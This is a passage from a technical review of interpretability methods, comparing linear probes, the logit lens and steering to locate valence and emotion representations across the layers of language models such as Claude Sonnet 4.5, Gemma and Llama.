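| Layer-11 probe, penalty on absolute weights | 60.9% |
| Layer-11 probe, penalty on squared weights | 63.6% |

The best probe scored 54 points above chance, but word counts alone could provide 45 of those points. The remaining 9 points are the evidence that the layer contains information about emotion beyond vocabulary. This evidence also depends on the type of probe, because a probe using only class averages would have made the layer seem to contain less information about emotion than the words do.

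Words alone predict some properties better than others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safety training, where certain words are strong clues. For sentiment, it reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used the model's states. The paper attributes this gap to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

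Comparing a probe with a baseline is fair only if the baseline has as many labels as the probe. In the same study, the TF-IDF score for toxicity rose from 0.84 with 500 labels to 0.90 with about 5,000.

The baseline also has to work properly. Bianco and Shiller report an AUC of 0.259 for a word-count classifier, which they convert to 0.741 by reversing its answers. But their pain prompts contain the word "pain" and their pleasure prompts contain "pleasure" instead, so word counts alone can separate them perfectly. A score well below chance suggests a fault in the baseline, so the gap between 0.741 and 1.00 is not evidence of information beyond the words.

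A stronger test uses texts whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which abilities a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three parts of the answer right 60% of the time, compared with 36 to 39% for three text-only classifiers, one of them based on a sentence encoder. An equivalent test for valence would use cheerful descriptions of disasters and grim descriptions of good news.

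### A separate text encoder

Word counts capture a text's meaning poorly, so Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate model that turns texts into vectors representing their content. This tested whether a good description of each task was enough to predict Gemma's utilities. The probes trained on the models' own states predicted utilities better, and the gap widened when the probes had not been trained on the test topic.

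This control is stricter than a lexical baseline, but it doesn't cleanly separate description from evaluation. Gilg and colleagues point out that they trained the encoder's probe on the same utilities, so it may pick up some evaluative information. In one test, at the end of the user's message, the encoder's probe separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe on the model's states did. Outperforming the encoder's probe is therefore good evidence that the model's states contain additional information, but the states may contain more than descriptions even when their probe does worse.

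When there are several baselines, the fair comparison is with the strongest one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports the probe's top accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline. This is a better summary than raw accuracy, though picking the best of many layers can inflate the top accuracy.

### Reading a peak off a flat curve

When probes are fitted at every layer, the layer with the highest score can be a misleading guide to where the model represents the property. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues found that the correlation with utility was already about 0.6 at layer 2, rose smoothly, and stayed nearly level from layer 26 to layer 35. It peaked at layer 32 (0.825) for the token that closes the user's message and at layer 29 (0.835) for the next token.

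Moving the probe by one token shifted the peak by three layers. The two peak correlations differ by 0.01, which is about the standard error of a correlation this size with 1,000 test tasks. These results support the claim that preference is about equally readable across a band of ten layers, but not that it is located at layer 32.

When researchers probe many places in a model, the highest of the noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, and its location is partly due to chance. Bianco and Shiller, for example, probed 320 combinations of 16 layers, five token positions and four kinds of state. Choosing the layer on one set of texts and reporting its score on another corrects the overestimate. Repeating the whole analysis on different samples of texts shows how much the location of the highest score varies.

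The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but that probes on the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that the first-layer probes may be more accurate because word identity is easier to read there. A valence probe's accuracy could peak in an early layer for the same reason.

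### An emotion probe that passed its test and failed on ordinary text

Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors respond to the emotion that is relevant at each point in a text. The researchers also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 continuously represents how a character feels, even when the character is talking about something else. They created dialogues in which a character with a given emotion expressed it, hid it, or had no occasion to show it. They then trained a logistic regression probe to classify 15 emotions from the model's internal states during that character's turns, holding out 10% of the data for testing.

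| Dialogue | Accuracy (chance 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Emotion expressed naturally | 71.3% |
| Emotion hidden | 76.0% |
| Not expressed, neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Not expressed, writing a story | 76.0% |
| Not expressed, discussing other people | 82.6% |

These scores are far above chance, but the differences between conditions give reason to doubt that the model tracks unspoken emotions. The probe did better when the character discussed other people without showing any emotion than when the character expressed the emotion openly. If the probe were detecting the character's feelings, open expression should be the easiest case.

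Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents. The passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content, and readings were very low overall. In the same test, the original emotion vectors had given high readings on passages that matched their emotions. The researchers suspect that the new probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues, which the held-out dialogues would have shared.

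The model may still have a lasting record of a character's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this record could be nonlinear, or that the model might store the information at earlier token positions and retrieve it through attention only when needed.

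## What does it mean when lens and probe disagree?

When a probe detects valence at a layer where the logit lens shows none, both results can be correct. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) treats both tools as linear readouts, so whether their results agree depends largely on how similar their directions are.

### One formula for both tools

To compare the two tools, we need a single number from the lens. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities, which is the anchor-word score with one word on each side. For "good" and "bad", the two readings are

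lens contrast = d · norm(h), where d = W_U[good] − W_U[bad]

probe reading = w · h + b

The model's training fixed d, while the labels determine w. If we ignore normalisation, the agreement between the readings depends on both directions and on how the states vary across texts:

correlation = (d · Σw) / √((d · Σd)(w · Σw))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's states. If all coordinates varied equally and independently, this correlation would be the cosine between d and w. In real states, the cosine can be misleading. Suppose d = (1, 0) and w = (1, 0.1), and the second coordinate varies independently with 100 times the standard deviation of the first, as an extreme coordinate might. The cosine is 0.995, but the correlation is 0.10.

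Directions at right angles can also give readings that agree perfectly. In the toy network, valence starts in the third coordinate, and the next layer adds it to the first, where "good" and "bad" have their components. Suppose a fourth coordinate is 1 for positive text and −1 for negative text, and no later layer or output token uses it. The lens direction is d = (2, 0, 0, 0), and the readings are as follows.

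| State | Lens contrast | Probe along the third coordinate | Probe along the fourth coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, positive text | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Early, negative text | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Late, positive text | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Late, negative text | −4 | −2 | −1 |

At the early layer, the lens gives identical readouts for the two texts, while both probes separate them. At the late layer, the lens and both probes all separate the texts, although their directions are perpendicular to one another.

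We need an intervention to tell the two probes apart. Setting the third coordinate to zero at the early layer makes the network's outputs for the two texts identical, while setting the fourth to zero changes nothing. In practice, a fitted probe would mix the two coordinates. Ridge regression would give the third twice the weight of the fourth, so only part of the probe's direction would affect the network's outputs.

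*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds a similar mixture in real models. For concepts including sentiment and toxicity, it traces which components feed into a probe's reading and which feed into the output logits. Some components feed into both, but others feed only into the probe.

Normalisation slightly complicates the comparison because a change perpendicular to d can still shrink or enlarge the contrast, though it can't reverse its sign. When Chlenski and colleagues removed sentences from prompts, these indirect effects were small in the two models they plotted.

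### Four possible results

At any layer, each tool can succeed or fail, which gives four combinations. Each has several explanations.

| Result | Possible explanations | Tests to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | The layer holds valence in a form close to the output; both tools respond to the prompt's wording; both detect the tone of the coming reply | Texts with the same words but different meanings; texts that call for the same reply |
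| Only the probe succeeds | Later layers turn the information into words; they use it without doing so; they never use it; the probe learned a quirk of its training texts | Jacobian lens; ablation, measuring choices as well as words; new topics and a lexical baseline |
| Only the lens succeeds | The probe had too few labels or poor ones; the labels describe a different property; the lens favours one token or repeats the input | Scoring d on the probe's test labels; matched texts |
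| Neither succeeds | The information is absent, nonlinear, or at another token position | Nonlinear probe with a control task; other positions |

The probe often succeeds where the lens fails. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) applied both to the same analogy questions in Gemma-2-9B, and the probe's probability for the correct answer typically rose at earlier layers than the lens's.

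Some of these gaps between lens and probe arise because the two are tested differently. A probe often chooses between two classes, while researchers may count the lens as successful only if it ranks the right token first among 256,000. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on the first test and almost never on the second. Using the good–bad contrast for the lens and computing an AUC for both tools removes this difference.

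When only the lens succeeds, the layer itself is less likely to be the reason. A linear probe with enough labelled examples could learn the direction d and do at least as well as the lens on the same labels. If the probe does worse, it probably overfitted, or its labels measure something else. For example, a lens contrast could detect that the model is about to apologise, while a probe trained on the user's mood finds nothing because the user sounds cheerful.

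When neither tool succeeds, the information may still be encoded nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes did, in several languages. But a flexible probe can also produce false positives. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks to read the typical colour of an object from model states. The correct colour was among the network's top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time. Networks trained on shuffled labels scored 88 to 99% on the same measure, because there are so few common colours that a network can score well just by listing them.

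### Which success counts for more?

Kongmanee argues that success with the logit lens is much more informative than success with a probe. A probe can easily find some direction that works in a high-dimensional state, but the lens succeeds only if the answer lies along a direction that the model uses for output.

A probe could separate the 36 prompts in Bianco and Shiller's game however they were labelled, but a lens contrast that researchers choose in advance has no parameters to fit. If the labels were random, the contrast would have about a one in nine billion chance of ranking all 18 pain prompts above all 18 pleasure prompts.

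This advantage applies to overfitting but not to confounding, since the lens could separate these prompts just by responding to the word "pain". Researchers also lose some of the advantage if they try many anchor words and layers and report the best combination.

Another argument for the lens is that its accuracy predicts where interventions work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how often the lens ranked the right answer first at each layer, for tasks such as naming a country's language. Billa then steered the models towards a chosen answer, using the difference between the average hidden states for that answer and for the others. In each of five models, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the size of the steering effect across 24 pairs of answer classes. A logistic regression probe was over 93% accurate at every layer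 of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect.

These results favour the lens, but there are several reasons not to apply them directly to valence:

- The lens and this kind of steering share some arithmetic. Adding a vector v changes the final logits by roughly W_U v, so steering towards "Spanish" works best when v matches that token's output direction, which is also what the lens needs.
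- Answers that the lens never finds are mostly impossible to steer towards, and they account for part of the correlation. Among answer classes with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models, though at least 0.84 in the other three.
- Lens success did not guarantee steering. For odd and even numbers, the lens's accuracy reached 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003. The token "odd" ranked 13,440th when Billa decoded the steering direction.
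- The target was always a single next token. A model's evaluation of a task could affect its whole reply without favouring any one word at the start.

Like a probe, the logit lens provides only correlational evidence. *What do your logits know?* (2026) warns that probes measure whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. This applies to the lens too, since later layers can cancel a high logit for "bad".

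Nadaf's experiments show that the lens can miss directions that strongly affect the output. Nadaf took a model's average state after 15 worked examples of a task, subtracted its average state without examples, and added the difference to new prompts. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this made the model do the task, even though the right answer had rarely appeared in the logit lens's top ten at any layer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the difference at layer 4 produced the correct capital city 88% of the time, while the lens's best result was 5.6%. Nonlinear probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases.

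Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Nadaf counted a steered run as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but counted the lens as correct only if it decoded the capital as the next token. Even after successful steering, the lens decoded the capital at most 7.8% of the time at any layer. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction, so the model probably often wrote another token before the capital.

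The opposite result, where the lens succeeded but steering failed, occurred in only 3 of the 72 combinations. Two of these involved rewriting a sentence with the opposite sentiment, the only evaluative task in the set. For that task, Nadaf replaced the top-ten test with a choice between positive and negative, so guessing alone could exceed the 10% threshold for success.

The two studies are compatible because they steered models towards different things. Billa's directions represent answers, while Nadaf's directions act more like instructions that later layers have to carry out. An evaluation that leads a model to refuse a task may be closer to an instruction. Lens success is therefore better evidence than probe success that information is close to being put into words, and it is less likely to come from overfitting. But lens failure is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information,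 and neither kind of success can replace an intervention.

### Following a direction through the layers

The two tools are more useful together. Researchers can fit a probe direction at every layer, measure the cosine between each pair of directions, and decode each direction through the unembedding matrix.

In the original toy network with three coordinates, the difference of means points along (0, 0, 1) at the early layer and along (1, 0, 1) at the late one, and the cosine between them is 0.71. Decoding the early direction changes no logit, while decoding the late one, scaled to length one, raises "good" by 0.71 and lowers "bad" by the same amount. So the network already had valence at the early layer and later moved it towards the output directions. A probe would be perfectly accurate at both layers, so its accuracy would not reveal the move.

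Gilg and colleagues found a more gradual version of this in their preference probes. From about layer 26 onwards, probes at different layers pointed in similar directions. Earlier probes could also predict utility, but their directions didn't match the later ones. An early probe and a late probe with similar accuracy may therefore be detecting different things, such as the topic of a task in the early layer and how much the model favours the task in the late one.

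A high cosine between probes at different layers may only mean that the residual stream carried information forward from the earlier layer. A low cosine may mean that a layer moved the information to a different direction, that the early probe relied on vocabulary, or that the fits were noisy. To estimate the noise, researchers can fit two probes at the same layer on separate halves of the texts and treat their cosine as the highest to expect between layers. They can also apply one layer's probe to another layer's states to test directly whether the same direction still works.

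In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used the combined method on a direction that tracks whether Qwen3-8B expects its current approach to succeed. The directions before layer 13 were nearly perpendicular to those after it, which they took as a sign that the representation emerges in the middle layers. They then decoded the layer-21 direction and reported that many of its top 30 tokens related to "positive encouragement".

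The full list is less clear than the three examples Jiang and colleagues give, Chinese expressions for "figure out a way", "bonus points" and "go further", which rank 15th, 16th and 29th. The first four entries mean "other issues", "omission", "this is the real" and "mining, etc.", and the list also contains fragments of a celebrity's name and of "Afghanistan". Entries such as "omission", "won't again" and "next time" would suit a direction about correcting mistakes at least as well. Steering provides better evidence for their interpretation, since pushing the model along the direction made it correct itself less often.

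A sensible word list shows only that a direction is partly aligned with the output vectors of those words. The direction may not encode the property in the labels, and the model may not use it. People who look for a theme in 30 tokens will often find one, so researchers should have a blinded grader compare the list with lists from random directions and from probes trained on shuffled labels.

A nonsensical list of top tokens is even less informative. Some of Nadaf's directions steered models with over 90% accuracy, but their top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aday".

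For middle layers, the Jacobian lens may give a better word list than the logit lens, because it accounts for what later layers usually do to a direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to rank every token by the dot product between the direction and that token's J-lens vector, and also to rebuild the direction from positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors.

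### Both tools on emotion

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing both tools on the same evaluative information. It studies Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model (layers 0 to 27) that processes text, audio and images. It uses 375 samples expressing anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness for the probes. With the logit lens, it tracks the rank of the word for an emotion in 90 runs with prompts designed to evoke anger, joy or sadness.

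| Measurement | Layer |
|---|---|
| Steering has its largest effect on the tone of the reply | 19 |
| Probe reaches 95% of its best accuracy | 20 |
| Emotion word enters the lens's top 50 | 23 |
| Probe reaches its best accuracy | 27 |

The emotion word's median rank in the logit lens was in the tens of thousands up to layer 22, then rose to first or second at layer 23. So for several layers, the probe could identify emotions whose words ranked very low in the lens.

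The exact order is less certain, because Wang and colleagues used different texts for the two tools. They also trained these probes on audio or images and tested them on text, so the probe's curve shows at which layers emotion is represented in a form shared by several kinds of input. A probe trained on text could peak at a different layer. The order also depends on the cut-offs. With a top-1,000 criterion, the lens might have detected emotion at an earlier layer.

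Wang and colleagues found that steering worked best about four layers before the lens showed the emotion word, whereas Billa found that it usually worked best at the layers with the highest lens accuracy. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues scored the tone of a reply of up to 80 tokens. Later layers and later tokens can turn a change in tone into many different words, so the steering direction doesn't have to match any one of them. Steering at layer 27, where the probe was most accurate, had no more effect on joy than adding a random direction. A layer study of valence should therefore test interventions directly rather than rely on either tool's best layer.

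### A procedure for a layer study

The following procedure uses the same texts for both tools and keeps the three claims about a layer separate.

1. Choose one target, such as the valence of a described situation, and write pairs of texts that differ in it but share most of their words. Include neutral texts, and divide everything by topic into sets for fitting, choosing settings and final testing.
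2. Record the states of every layer at the same token positions for both tools. Include the last token before the reply and the ends of sentences.
3. Choose the anchor words before looking at any results. Compute the lens contrast at each layer, together with the anchors' total probability, and repeat it with the Jacobian lens.
4. Fit a linear probe at each layer. Report an AUC on the test topics for the probe, both lenses and a lexical baseline. AUC depends only on the ranking of the texts, so a constant bias in a lens has no effect on it.
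5. Set conditions that a layer must meet before its probe readings count. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) requires a probe for a motive to separate texts about new events and to stay stable when an irrelevant sentence is added. For competitive motives, a sentence that denies the motive must also not register as the motive. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4, only layers 27 to 45 passed for competitive motives. A valence probe could face the same tests, with "I'm not happy" as the denial.
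6. Place each layer in the table of four results. Report the correlation between the two readings across texts as well as their AUCs, because two tools can score equally well while making different mistakes.
7. Compare the probe directions between layers and decode them, with random and shuffled-label directions as controls.
8. Ablate the probe's direction and the lens's direction separately, and compare the effects with those of random directions. Barez and colleagues also describe patching only the component that a probe reads from one run into another, which tests whether that component is enough to change the output. Measure the model's choices as well as its wording, since an intervention that only makes "good" more likely as the next word may leave the model's preferences unchanged.

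## At which layers can valence and emotion be read?

Researchers looked for sentiment inside language models before they looked for particular emotions. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single "sentiment neuron" in a recurrent network trained only to predict the next byte of text. According to Hollowell's summary, Tigges and colleagues (2023) later found that transformers represent sentiment along a linear direction in the residual stream, and that this direction affects the output. Some of this information was at neutral tokens such as punctuation marks and names, so a probe that reads only the emotional words would miss it.

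### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues published the most extensive study of emotion in a language model so far. They built vectors for 171 emotions, such as "afraid" and "worthless", by averaging Claude Sonnet 4.5's states over stories about each one. They prompted for stories that didn't use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so a nervous character has sweaty palms or paces outside an office. This removes the most obvious lexical clue, but words like "sweaty" and "pacing" still hint at the emotion.

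Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to see how the 171 vectors are arranged. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on, without using any human ratings. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It correlated at 0.81 with human valence ratings from a 1977 study. The second component accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with arousal, the intensity of an emotion, which is high for rage and excitement and low for gloom and serenity.

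Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this arrangement surprising, and expect a simple text-embedding model to produce a similar one. They compared it at 14 evenly spaced layers in the central part of the model and found it fairly stable from the early-middle layers onwards. But in the stories, the wording, the events and the character's feelings all agree, so two layers could arrange the emotions the same way even if one responds to emotional words and the other to what is happening.

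### From the word to the situation to the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing the vectors' readings at each layer and token between messages that differ in only a few words.

In one pair of messages, a user married for ten years says things have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party with friends and live music. At the words "hard" and "good", the readings for "happy" differed most in the early layers. Over the identical words about the party, the readings hardly differed in the early layers but still differed in the late ones. The late-layer states at "party" therefore depend on the state of the marriage, while the early-layer states depend mostly on the word "party".

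The Tylenol message gave a different result at the digit where its two versions diverge. The digits 1 and 8 have no emotional meaning of their own, and the early layers showed no clear difference between them. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. This matches the danger of the dose rather than the user's cheerful tone, and it agrees with the Jacobian lens readout for a nearly identical message.

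The results for negation are less clear, because they depend on the token. At the word "happy", the early layers gave similar positive readings for "feeling happy" and "not feeling happy". By the late layers, the reading for the negated version had dropped to near zero. At "now", the last word of the statement, the readings for the two versions differed even in the early layers. Early layers can therefore contain some information about context, at least at a token after the whole phrase.

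The last experiment used 16 messages in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. At the emotion words, the matching vectors had high readings from the early layers onwards. At a later word such as "her", the reading for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones. The word "her" has no valence, so the model must have retrieved the emotion from earlier in the text.

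Together these results suggest that readings in early layers depend mainly on the local word, while later readings depend on the situation and on what the model is about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues call the early-middle representations "sensory" and the middle-late ones "action" representations. The architecture makes an order like this likely, because it takes several steps to combine the number, the drug and the user's relief and work out that a dose is dangerous.

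The evidence is a small set of hand-written examples, including one about a marriage and one about an overdose. Anthropic hasn't published the number of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so readers can't convert "early" and "late" into layer numbers to compare it with other models.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether late readings reflect the coming reply. They wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone from the user's, such as a cheerful plan to drive through the night without sleep. They then let the model write 20 tokens and measured the emotion vectors on them. Readings at the colon after "Assistant" correlated at 0.87 with those on the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The reading for "loving" rose at the colon in all eight cases, even when the user was rude.

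A comparison with the base model supports the same conclusion. Training as an assistant raised the readings at the colon for "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were larger in later layers, as we would expect if those layers prepare the reply, since the training changes how the model replies. However, Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors for both models and assumed that the vectors keep their meaning through training.

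### How early valence appears in open models

Hollowell repeated the story method on the base version of Gemma 2 27B and measured all 46 layers. The table shows the average correlation of the first component with human valence ratings and of the second with arousal ratings.

| Layers | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Input token vectors | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0–11 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 12–21 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
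| 22–26 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 27–34 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 35–40 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 41–45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The first row is in effect a lexical baseline, because it averages the vectors of the words in each story without running the model. The correlation with valence does not rise above this baseline in the first 22 layers. It rises between layers 22 and 27, where the overall arrangement of the emotions also changes. This fits the pattern in Claude, where the early layers mostly reflect words.

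Arousal develops later and less steadily. Before layer 27, its correlation with the second component changes sign from layer to layer, so the table gives only its absolute value for those layers. Even at layer 31, the result depends on including many emotions. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation for arousal fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

The valence figures also have wide margins of error because they are based on 45 emotions. At layer 31, the correlation is 0.72 with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference from Claude's 0.81 could be due to chance.

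*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to two smaller models with opposite profiles, Apertus-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers). In Apertus, the first component had almost no correlation with human valence ratings up to layer 17. The correlation then rose from 0.17 at layer 18 to above 0.60 by layer 21, and peaked at 0.76. In Gemma, the correlation reached 0.83 at layer 16, but on one of the two sets of stories it fell to near zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers.

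The first principal component is whatever direction the emotion vectors vary along most, not a valence probe. The measurements therefore don't support the conclusion that Gemma-4-E4B computes valence early and then discards it.

Suppose each emotion vector has two independent coordinates, one for valence and one for how social the emotion is, with standard deviations of 2 and 1.5. The first principal component is then valence, and its correlation with valence is 1. If a later layer doubles the sociability coordinate, that coordinate's standard deviation becomes 3. The first principal component is then sociability, and its correlation with valence is 0. A linear probe could read valence perfectly at both layers.

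Something like this may have happened in Gemma-4-E4B. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the arrangement of the emotions at different layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size. CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers. It is 0.80 in the two-coordinate example, so the first component can lose valence completely while the overall arrangement changes only moderately. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the valence information is preserved. A probe trained on valence ratings at every layer would test this directly.

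Valence may also lie along a smaller component in the early layers of Apertus. But the arrangement changed sharply between layers 12 and 21, with a CKA as low as 0.33 between some pairs of layers. A real reorganisation in the middle of Apertus is therefore more plausible than a real loss of valence in Gemma.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, measured distances between emotions instead of relying on a single component. They asked models to pick the emotion of Reddit comments from a list and kept the comments each model classified correctly. At each layer, they averaged the states over all tokens and trained a classifier for every pair of emotions. They used each classifier's accuracy as the distance between its two emotions, since emotions that are far apart should be easy to separate. From these distances, they drew a two-dimensional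 map of the emotions, then rotated and scaled it to fit a map of human valence and arousal ratings.

The fit was better than chance in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B (including all of the last 14), and 34 of 80 in Llama-3-70B-Instruct (mostly later ones). The average accuracy in telling the emotions apart was above 0.9 at every layer in Gemma, while in Mistral the averages ranged from about 0.55 to 0.89.

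These counts are approximate. When Choi and Weber drew the maps with another method, UMAP, the number of matching layers rose to 41 in Gemma, fell to 10 in Mistral and stayed at 34 in Llama. At most 17 emotions had human ratings, so a layer could also fail the test because there were too few data points. The results support the view that the match starts early in Gemma-2-9B and later in Mistral-7B, but they don't show exactly where it starts in either model.

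### Reading one token or all of them

Findings about depth differ partly because researchers read the state at different places in the text. The story studies and Choi and Weber average over many tokens, including the emotional words. Other studies read only the last token, which is often a colon and has no information about emotion until attention brings it in from earlier tokens.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token in ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The texts were short descriptions of events, each labelled with the emotion its writer had reported, out of 13. The prompt gave a few solved examples and ended with "Answer:", so the next token should be an emotion. In all ten models, the probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the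 middle. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy stopped improving after layer 10.

Attention patterns in the same model suggest why. Layer 9 was the first at which the last token attended strongly to the emotionally important words in the description. Activation patching gave a similar timing. Copying the last token's state from one description into another had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 it usually transferred the emotion label. The levelling-off therefore shows when the emotion reaches the token that produces the answer, though the states at the emotional words may have contained it much earlier.

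Probing the last token and averaging over tokens can give different results for almost the same model. Tak and colleagues found that emotion information consolidates around the middle layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, while Choi and Weber found human-like maps in nearly all layers of Gemma-2-9B. Both findings can be right because the two methods measure different things.

The emotion vectors are more reliable over a passage than at a single token, even the token with the highest reading. Hollowell ran the 171 Gemma 2 vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents. For 90 of them, the highest reading across all the documents fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Eight of the ten vectors related to joy peaked at the same digit, which was part of a placeholder for someone's name. Of the 148 top documents that contained the vector's own emotion word, only 9 had their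 highest reading on that word. The surrounding passages usually did match the emotion.

### Asking the model about the emotion

Changing the prompt can move the best layer for reading emotion by about 20 layers, even when the model, the texts and the token position stay the same. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) set out to explain why Tak and colleagues had found emotion in the middle layers while Palma and colleagues (2025) had found it in the early ones. Maheswaran and Desarkar trained last-token probes for six emotions on several datasets, with and without an instruction to identify the emotion. The table shows the probes' accuracy on tweets at four of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

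| Prompt | Layer 3 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Instruction to identify the emotion | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Instruction and worked examples | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Longer version of the instruction | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

With only the tweets as input, the probe did best in layers 3 to 7 and slightly worse afterwards. With the short instruction added, it kept improving up to layer 25. Whether emotion appears to be located in the early or late layers therefore depends on whether the input includes the instruction.

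The likely reason is that the instruction requires the model to produce an emotion word at the last token, so the probe can read the coming answer there. Without the instruction, the model only has to continue the tweet, and the author's emotion may matter little for the next word. Tak and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the wording and the number of examples, but the model's task was still to name an emotion, so their result may not hold when the model isn't asked for one.

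The last row complicates this explanation. When Maheswaran and Desarkar made the instruction as long as the prompt with worked examples, while keeping its intent, the advantage disappeared. They conclude that length alone doesn't explain the benefit of examples. But the result also means that asking for the emotion doesn't always make it readable in late layers, and it isn't clear why the longer request failed.

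The two studies' results also differ on how the emotion gets to the last token. Tak and colleagues could transfer an emotion by patching only the attention or MLP outputs in a few middle layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar had little success with this, even when they patched five layers at once, and could transfer emotions reliably only by replacing the residual stream. It is therefore better established when the change happens than which parts of the model cause it.

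### What the texts contribute

Emotion is easier to read in early layers when the text states it openly. Without an instruction, a probe at layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 0.89 on emotional scenarios that a language model had written, compared with 0.57 on tweets. On lines from everyday dialogues, accuracy was 1.00 from layer 16 onwards. People rarely agree that well about emotions, so some nearly identical lines may have been in both the training and test data, which would make this dataset a poor guide to the layers at which emotion can be read.

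The stories used to build emotion vectors matter less for valence than for arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues had Apertus and Gemma each write a set of stories, then ran both models on both sets. The peak correlation with valence was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations. Apertus still developed valence late on Gemma's stories, and Gemma still peaked early on Apertus's, so differences in the stories can't explain the models' opposite profiles. For arousal, the highest correlation was 0.21 on Apertus's stories and 0.45 on Gemma's, perhaps because Gemma's stories vary more in intensity.

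Each set had only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the studies of Claude and Gemma 2 27B. Small samples make the vectors noisier, which could make the valence direction harder to detect at some layers. But neither the sample size nor the choice of stories would obviously make the profile fall in one model and rise at the same depth in the other, so a difference between the models is still the best explanation.

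The layers where valence is strongest differ even within the Gemma family. By the first-component measure, they are the later layers in Gemma 2 27B and the early layers in Gemma-4-E4B. These two models differ in generation, size, architecture and training, and Hollowell used a base model while van der Ben and colleagues used instruction-tuned ones. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would need to change one at a time, for example by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B on the same stories.

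Even if studies agreed on the layers where valence can be read, the valence direction could still differ between those layers. In Apertus, van der Ben and colleagues found that the direction at one layer often had little in common with the direction at another, even within the later layers where valence was easy to read. Maheswaran and Desarkar found that emotion directions from one dataset worked on the others with little loss of accuracy. These findings are compatible, because a direction can transfer between kinds of text and still fail at another layer.

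### Whose valence, and valence of what

"Valence" and "emotion" also mean different things across these studies. The story vectors are about fictional characters. Choi and Weber's labels come from people judging Reddit comments, and Tak and colleagues' from people describing their own experiences.

Even within one conversation, the direction depends on whose emotion it is. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote dialogues in which a human and an assistant have different emotions, and built separate vectors for the current speaker and the other speaker. For the same emotion, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The vectors for the current speaker were similar whether that speaker was the human or the assistant, and replacing the two with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern.

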